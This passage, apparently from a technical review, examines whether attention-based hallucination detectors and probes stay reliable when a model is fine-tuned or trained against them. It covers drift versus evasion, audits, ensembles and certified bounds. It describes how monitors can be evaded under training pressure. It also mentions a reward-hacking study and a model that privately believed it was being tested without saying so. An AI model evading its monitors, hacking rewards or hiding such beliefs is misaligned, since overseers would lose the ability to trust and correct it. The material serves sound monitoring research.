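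Duan's probes read hidden states. For an attention-graph detector, the risk depends on which heads training changes, since SinkProbe can work with as few as 38 sink scores. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) tracked which heads helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solve mathematics problems during training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, brought many new heads into use. About half of them appeared within 100 steps, and most remained at the end. With reinforcement learning, heads came into use and dropped out as the reward fluctuated, and the final set was small.

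Other studies find a similar difference. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning replaced many of a model's internal features, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning acted through the few heads that attend to an empty reasoning block, a part of the prompt that tells the model to answer without reasoning first. Only five to seven heads per model placed at least 10% of their attention on this block. Changes this concentrated could disable a sink-based detector or leave it unaffected, depending on whether it uses the same heads. However, none of these studies measured sink scores, and a head can become more important to an answer without its attention changing.

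In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) measured attention sinks in language models that developers had extended to process images. The average attention on the first token in late layers was at least 70% in two of these models but ranged from 0.005% to 50% in three others. The two with strong sinks use a normalization step that rescales each head's query and key vectors to a standard size. Sinks tend to have large hidden-state values, so without this step, a change in a head's matrices can shift their matching scores more than those of other tokens.

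They also derived a limit on how much a sink can lose. Let G be the log-odds of the attention on a sink before training, and B the largest change in the gap between its matching score and any other token's. The sink then keeps at least a share

1 / (1 + e^(B − G))

of the attention. A sink with 76% of the attention has a G of about 1.2. If B is 0.5, the sink keeps at least 67%. If B is 5, the guarantee falls to about 2%.

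The released models differ in more than their training on images, so Choi and colleagues also trained one 3-billion-parameter model both with images and on text alone. Training on images lowered their measure of sink strength, a median log-odds, from 0.41 to 0.20, or from about 60% to 55% of attention. Training on text alone kept it between 0.58 and 0.65, or about 64% to 66%. Sinks can evidently survive ordinary text fine-tuning, and training on images had a much smaller effect here than the differences between released models suggest.

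Choi and colleagues found that, within each released model, average attention on the first token differed by at most 0.02 between prompts where the model followed instructions and prompts where it did not. The differences between models were much larger, so a cutoff chosen for one model could be useless for another. They studied instruction-following rather than hallucination, and averaging may have hidden larger differences in single heads.

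### What happens to a sink detector when the sinks disappear?

Some newer designs largely remove sinks. Softmax makes each token's attention sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend somewhere, and a sink with a small value vector does little harm. Gated attention offers an alternative, by multiplying the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

O_u = g_u Σ A_ui V_i.

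The model computes the gate g_u from the current token's hidden state, and a gate near zero suppresses the head's output, so the head doesn't need a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that this gating eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with a separate gate for each head, but only to 30.1% with one gate shared by all heads. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that strong sinks remain when gates are based only on a token's position or identity.

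As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, gating does not alter the causal mask or softmax. The attention map is still triangular, so the eigenvalues in LapEigvals still equal sink scores minus self-attention. Their sizes change, however. Suppose that every later token places 46.7% of its attention on the first token in an ordinary model and 4.8% in a gated one, and divides the rest in the same proportions in both. All other weights are then larger by a factor of 0.952/0.533, or about 1.79. For a long text with one secondary sink, this might give:

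| | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| First token's sink score | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Secondary sink's score | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Secondary sink's self-attention | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Secondary sink's eigenvalue | 0.12 | 0.21 |

SinkProbe's largest feature falls from 0.47 to 0.36, while LapEigvals' largest rises from 0.12 to 0.21. A probe of either kind trained on the old values would misread the new ones.

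A probe trained on the gated model could adjust to the new scale, but it might have less useful signal. Binkowski and colleagues found that the leading sink, usually the start-of-text marker, gives a strong signal of hallucination, and gating removes most of that sink. Secondary sinks might still be informative. But when a gate is nearly closed, the head's attention at that token hardly affects the output, so some of the remaining features could be noise. The models used to test SinkProbe all have ordinary attention, so its accuracy on gated models is unknown.

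### Changes in length, language and temperature

Changes in input length can shift a detector's scores even if the model stays the same. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token's sink score is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/T. That is 0.29 for 10 tokens, 0.05 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000, although the head behaves the same way each time. If each later token instead places half its attention on the first token, the score stays between 0.50 and 0.55. A strong sink makes the top score depend less on length, and a detector on a gated model may lose this stability.

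For language, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors on English or Arabic versions of the same TruthfulQA questions and tested them on both. The detectors combined features of hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
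| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |

Phi-4-mini's detector lost almost no performance when transferred between languages, while SILMA's ranked answers worse than chance in both directions. Arabic tokens generally had lower probabilities, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled each language's features separately. A detector without this correction would probably transfer less well. Each test set had only about 190 questions, so small differences mean little.

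Changing the sampling temperature doesn't change a model's attention map for a given text. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the same patterns in hallucination probes on hidden states whether the model always chose the most likely word or sampled at temperature 0.7. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested measures of output entropy at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. Some became more accurate as the temperature rose, but the best measures stayed between 0.78 and 0.84. Neither result concerns attention graphs, but they suggest that moderate changes in temperature matter less than a change of language.

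### Telling drift from evasion

Many signs of a failed monitor fit both explanations:

| Observation | Under drift | Under evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Scores fall but errors don't | Possible | Expected |
| The old probe ranks cases backwards | Possible | Possible |
| A new probe works | Common in Duan's tests | Possible |
| A run without the monitor has the same loss | Expected | Not expected |
| A heavier penalty causes a larger loss | Not expected | Expected |

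A new probe's success doesn't show why the old one stopped working, because new probes recovered the signal both after Duan's ordinary fine-tuning and after training with direct penalties.

A comparison run without the monitor in the objective is more informative if the rest of the training is the same. The team should apply the old probe to the same fixed texts in both models, so that differences in what the models write can't affect the result. Several seeds are necessary because drift varies between runs. If accuracy falls only in the runs with the monitor, and falls further as the penalty grows, then including the monitor in training caused the drop.

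That still doesn't establish evasion, which also requires the errors to continue. In Fel and colleagues' reward-hacking experiments, the original probe lost some accuracy even without gradients. But the model had stopped cheating, and that change in behaviour may have changed the hidden states.

If the detector is a linear probe, the direction in which hidden states shifted is further evidence of whether training put pressure on it. A direct penalty pushes hidden states along the probe's coefficient vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, a random shift typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. A much closer match suggests pressure on the probe, but the shifts from ordinary fine-tuning aren't random either, so the shift in the comparison run is a better baseline.

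*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes detectors that take their attention features from a separate frozen model, which processes answers that another model may have written. Because that model is frozen, any fall in the detector's accuracy must come from a change in the texts, as with the frozen copies used for rewards. The texts may have changed because of pressure on the score, or because the users, topics or fine-tuning data are different.

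A team that downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't repeat the training with and without a monitor. It can measure whether an old detector still works on that model, but it may not be able to tell from the finished weights whether a failure came from drift or evasion.

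## What keeps an attention-based monitor reliable under training?

A team that trains its own model, unlike one that downloads finished weights, can decide in advance which detectors may influence training and can test the model and the detectors after every training stage.

### Keeping one detector out of training

The simplest precaution is to reserve one detector for measurement. The team keeps its score out of the loss and the reward, and doesn't look at it when choosing settings or checkpoints. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to lower that score, but the team gives up whatever the detector could have contributed to training.

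Checkpoint selection is easy to overlook because it changes no weights. If 20 checkpoints all have a true flag rate of 10%, and the team measures each on a different set of 1,000 answers, sampling error gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The lowest of the 20 will then average about 8.2%, so reporting that score would show a false improvement of about 1.8 points. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh answers corrects this error. But if the detector works better on some checkpoints than on others, the lowest flag rate may belong to the checkpoint where it works worst, and the team would need labeled answers to detect that.

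Something similar happened when Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) searched for better probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as they describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best designs improved less on test data than their validation scores suggested, partly because the search had favoured lucky random seeds. In another search, AlphaEvolve found inputs that counted as successes because they crashed the server. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimize. Their evidence is indirect here, because they optimized detectors rather than training a model against one.

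A detector held out of training can still lose accuracy through drift, or because it resembles the detector used in training. Suppose both are linear probes on the same features, with coefficient vectors of length 1. If training shifts the features by a distance t in the direction opposite the training probe's vector, that probe's score falls by t, and the held-out probe's score falls by t times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With a cosine of 0.8, the held-out probe's score falls 80% as much. The held-out detector should therefore use different evidence as well as different coefficients.

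Little research has tested how well attention-based monitoring works against a model that resists it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists as an open question whether probes can withstand deliberate evasion, particularly when developers optimize against the probes' scores.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of an earlier version. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K per answer can change the probability of any kind of answer by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K = 0.02.

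When a monitor reads a frozen copy of the model, its flags depend only on the text of the answer, so the inequality guarantees that a flag rate of 30% could not fall below 20%. This guarantee does not cover a monitor that reads the trained model's own attention, because two models can write the same answers, with a divergence of zero, and have different attention maps.

Under a direct penalty, adding a KL penalty could even make evasion more likely, because it discourages changes to the answers but not to the internal states. The limit is also weak for long answers. A divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 4 over 200 tokens, and √(4/2) is more than 1, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

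Training fewer parameters doesn't reliably protect a monitor either. Duan fine-tuned models with small LoRA matrices, and the old probes often lost accuracy. The losses may be larger for monitors applied to answers, as hallucination detectors are. In 12 comparisons, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

A team could instead run a fixed set of texts through both the model being trained and a frozen copy, and penalize differences in the monitored quantities. This would keep the old probe usable on similar texts, but it would require extra computation. It would also discourage some useful changes, because the model's internal state on a question should change when it learns a fact it used to guess.

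### Refitting the probe after each stage

Refitting means labelling new answers from the updated model and training a new probe on them. This corrects for drift from any cause, as long as the features still contain information about hallucinations. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantization. A team with many monitors can start with those most likely to have failed. Using Duan's predictor to choose which 30% of monitors to recheck found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses in monitor performance than simpler selection methods did.

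As the model improves, it takes more labelled answers to collect the same number of false ones. Collecting 200 false answers takes about 1,000 labelled answers at an error rate of 20% and about 5,000 at 4%. Harder questions produce more errors, but a probe trained on them may work less well on ordinary questions.

Duan's label-free repair avoids this problem by mapping the new model's hidden states back to the old model's. It may work less well for hallucination than for the properties Duan tested. Whether a prompt contains personal information doesn't depend on the model, but fine-tuning can change what the model knows. If it taught the model the capital of Australia, the map would be fitted to reproduce the old model's uncertainty, and the repaired monitor might flag an answer the model now knows.

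A new probe can also score well by picking up only the wording of the answers. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports that a classifier using only the words of each answer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on HaluBench, a hallucination benchmark, before the researchers filtered the data. The team can train a text-only classifier on the same labels to see how much of the probe's score wording alone could explain.

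If the team includes the refitted probe in the next training stage's loss, that stage can degrade it too.

### Checking facts outside the model

To find out whether the model makes fewer errors, the team has to check the model's answers against sources that don't depend on its internal states. Prasad and colleagues did this using a language model with web search, which cost far more than their probes. Such a check is practical only for a sample of answers.

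The following audit uses invented numbers. A model answers 1,000 questions before training, and the detector flags 300 of the answers (30%). After training, the detector flags 50 (5%). An independent check finds 200 false answers before training, and either 40 or 180 afterwards:

| | Before | After, 4% errors | After, 18% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| False answers | 200 | 40 | 180 |
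| False answers flagged | 160 | 30 | 25 |
| True answers flagged | 140 | 20 | 25 |
| Share of false answers flagged | 80% | 75% | 14% |
| Share of flagged answers that are false | 53% | 60% | 50% |

If the error rate fell to 4%, the model improved, provided it still answers the questions. If it fell only to 18%, the model is nearly as unreliable as before, and the detector has lost most of its signal.

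Checking only the flagged answers could hide the problem, because half of them are false in the bad case, almost the same share as before training. In that case, 155 of the 950 answers that passed are also false. A random sample of 50 passed answers would contain about eight false ones on average. In the good case, it would usually contain none or one.

The detector needs checking even in the good case. It flagged 17.5% of true answers before training, but only 20 of 960, or about 2%, afterwards. The model may have become more confident about facts it had already learned, or training may have lowered the detector's scores for all answers. The detector still catches 75% of false answers, but it was tested on only 40 of them, so that figure could easily be off by 13 points.

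The sample is large enough to distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 18%, but too small to show that the rate fell at all in the bad case. If each model answers a separate set of 1,000 questions, the difference between 20% and 18% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces that margin.

Mistakes by the grader matter most when errors are rare. If the grader accepts 10% of false answers and rejects 5% of true ones, a true error rate of 4% will appear as 8.4%, and 18% as 20.3%. Checking some of the labels by hand gives estimates of both kinds of mistake. If m is the share of false answers that the grader accepts, f the share of true answers that it rejects, and o the observed error rate, the corrected rate is

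(o − f) / (1 − m − f).

For an observed 8.4%, this gives (0.084 − 0.05)/0.85, or 4%.

In the bad case, the team still needs to know whether the attention maps contain the signal. It can first measure the old probe's AUROC on the new labels. If this is still high, a new cutoff may be enough. If it has fallen to, say, 0.60, the team fits a new probe to the same features. A score of 0.85 would mean the signal is still there and the new probe can replace the old one. A score near 0.60 would mean this kind of probe can't recover the signal with the available labels. The model's hidden states may still contain it, so a probe on those is a sensible next test.

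These scores also need margins of error. With cross-validation on all 1,000 answers, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.04 if 180 answers are false, and ±0.08 if only 40 are.

When a monitor and an independent check disagree, the check may be wrong. In the reward-hacking study by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the check applied fixed rules to the final answers only. The monitor raised 14 alarms on responses that the rules classed as honest, but a language-model judge found passages related to hacking in 10 of them. In one, the model had committed to an exploit in its reasoning but stopped before writing the final answer. Reading the responses behind these disagreements can therefore improve the check as well as the monitor.

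### Do several detectors give more protection?

If two detectors each miss 20% of false answers and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both miss 16.8% (0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8), so adding the second detector barely improves on the 20% that one detector misses alone.

Attention-based detectors are probably closer to the second case. SinkProbe and LapEigvals both depend on sink scores, and Binkowski and colleagues also link several other detectors to sinks. If training changes the sinks, all of these detectors may fail together. Low correlation before training doesn't rule this out, because two detectors can make different mistakes on ordinary answers and still depend on the same quantity, which training later changes.

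*FlashAttention with Statistics* measured what attention adds to other signals. Its detectors read the answers with frozen Qwen3 models. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version, in F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

| Features | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink scores from all heads | 0.592 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Hidden states | 0.557 | 0.742 | 0.670 |
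| Both | 0.594 | 0.791 | 0.671 |

The combination clearly beat both of its parts only on HaluBench. On each of the other datasets, one kind of feature did almost as well alone. Across four model sizes and three datasets, adding some form of attention feature to hidden states or output probabilities gave a statistically significant gain in 6 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, and never a significant loss. The study measured these gains in accuracy on ordinary answers and did not train a model against any of the detectors, so it doesn't show whether the combination would be harder to evade.

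A monitor that reads the text differs more from an attention-based monitor than one that reads hidden states does. Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text of requests the probe was uncertain about. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini alone. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower error than either, though the margins of error were wide. A version that sent fewer requests still beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

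This arrangement has a weakness if a team trains against the probe. Evasion would produce false answers with very low hallucination scores, which count as clear cases and so never reach the second model. The team can reduce this risk by also sending the second model a random share of low-scoring answers, as in the audit.

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It doesn't use attention weights, so shifting attention without changing the answers can't affect it. *CHORD* found that it transferred to new models better than attention probes did, but the combinations tested in *FlashAttention with Statistics* did not include it, so those results don't show how much it would add. Training can still lower semantic entropy by making the model more consistent, whether or not its answers are right. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital says "Sydney" six times in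 ten and "Canberra" four times, which gives an entropy of 0.67. If training makes it say "Sydney" every time, the entropy falls to zero while the error rate rises from 60% to 100%. The method also requires sampling several answers to every question.

### Low-rank cleaning and certified bounds

Graph researchers have tried to protect classifiers by cleaning the graph first. SVD-GCN uses low-rank cleaning, which keeps only the largest singular values of the graph's matrix. The result is the closest matrix of that rank, measured by the sum of squared differences, but it can still contain an attacker's changes, which the adaptive attack on SVD-GCN exploited.

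When almost every token attends mainly to the same sink, the attention map is close to rank one. Cleaning the map would keep the sink and might discard the weaker patterns that a detector needs. If training moved more attention to the sink, cleaning would not remove that change.

Cleaning also alters the map's structure. Reducing a map with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) to rank one gives approximately (0.95, 0.22) and (0.59, 0.14). The first token now attends to the second, and the rows no longer sum to 1. Because the map is no longer triangular, LapEigvals could no longer take the eigenvalues from its diagonal. Computing the singular values also takes much more computation than the original features did.

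Certification gives a stronger guarantee by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter a classifier's decision. In one method, the classifier labels many copies of a graph, each with a random selection of edges removed, and the majority label becomes the decision. Suppose each edge has a 90% chance of removal and 95% of the copies are labelled "hallucination". If an attacker adds five edges, all five are removed from 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies, so the labels of those copies don't change. Even if the other 41% were all labelled differently, at least 95 − 41 = 54% of the copies would still be labelled "hallucination". With six added edges, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate doesn't hold.

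This guarantee requires the classifier to work with a tenth of the edges and run on many copies. It also covers only the stability of the decision, so the method can certify that a detector will keep passing a false answer.

A limit of five changed edges doesn't fit training, because a single update can slightly change nearly every attention weight. A 200-token text has 20,100 of these weights per head, or about 20.6 million across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. A limit on the size of each change is more suitable. If no attention weight changes by more than t, no sink score does either. For a SinkProbe with 38 features and coefficients that average 1 in absolute size, the weighted sum then changes by at most 38t. For that sum to fall from 2 to 0, at least one attention weight must change by about 0.053 or more.

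This bound holds whatever caused the change, including training. But using it requires knowing how much the attention weights changed, and a small change to the model's weights can change the attention weights a lot. A matching score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. For example, if d is 128, the hidden state has length 64 and the key has length √128, an update that changes the query by a vector of length 0.64 (1% of the hidden state's length) can change the score by up to 0.64. If all of a token's scores can change that much, an attention weight can grow or shrink after softmax by a factor of up to e^1.28, or about 3.6.

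Updates to earlier layers also change the hidden state, so the worst-case change grows with depth. Actual changes are usually much smaller, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case. Measuring attention on a set of test texts after training avoids this problem, but the result covers only those texts.

### Monitors in production

Companies have mostly described using monitors that read hidden states rather than attention maps. Google has deployed probes based on work by Kramár and colleagues in public versions of Gemini. These probes detect misuse in users' requests, not hallucination, but their development shows that a change of input alone can make a monitor fail. One design missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. Training it on long prompts as well reduced the misses to about 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. A new design trained only on short prompts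 missed 3% of attacks in long ones. An audit of a hallucination detector should therefore include texts as long as those the detector will process in use.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Concern about unwritten reasoning has made monitoring internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

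An earlier tool of this kind also needed outside confirmation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods because training for reconstruction doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions.

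Software for running probes on live traffic also favours hidden states. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that can stop a response when a probe raises an alarm. The library gives probes access to hidden states and the outputs of attention layers, but not to attention weights. On a laptop running GPT-2, eight small probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the generation time. Khatri did not measure the overhead on the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run large models, and advises against using a probe as the only safety control.

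### The cost of attention maps

Attention weights are harder to obtain because fast software never stores them. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes the weights in small blocks and discards each block after use. Storage grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the weights for one layer with 32 heads take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 32,000.

Some measures can be computed without storing the attention map. For example, the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt is a running total along one row. Sink scores are harder because the final weights depend on blocks the software has not yet processed. If a token's first block contains the exponentials 2 and 1, the first weight appears to be 2/3, but if the next block adds 1 and 1, the weight becomes 2/5. A total along one row needs only one correction at the end, but a sink score adds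 weights from many rows, each with its own correction, so the software has to compute the matching scores a second time.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* describes code that does this. For Qwen3-8B, computing the measures behind five published detectors, including SinkProbe, added 16% to the processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it added about 170% and 6% at those lengths. On a text of 7,200 tokens with a 785-token answer, the code added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes, while storing the attention weights added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes.

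LapEigvals was not among the five detectors, but its eigenvalues depend only on sink scores and self-attention weights, which the code can compute. The code counts only attention from answer tokens, so a team would have to train its probe on that version of the scores. The Fiedler value depends on the whole pattern of connections, so the usual way of computing it requires the stored map. An iterative method could avoid storing the map but would have to recompute the matching scores many times.

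The code processes an answer only after the model has finished it. That is enough for auditing or for scoring answers with a frozen copy, but stopping a false answer halfway through would require a version that runs during generation.
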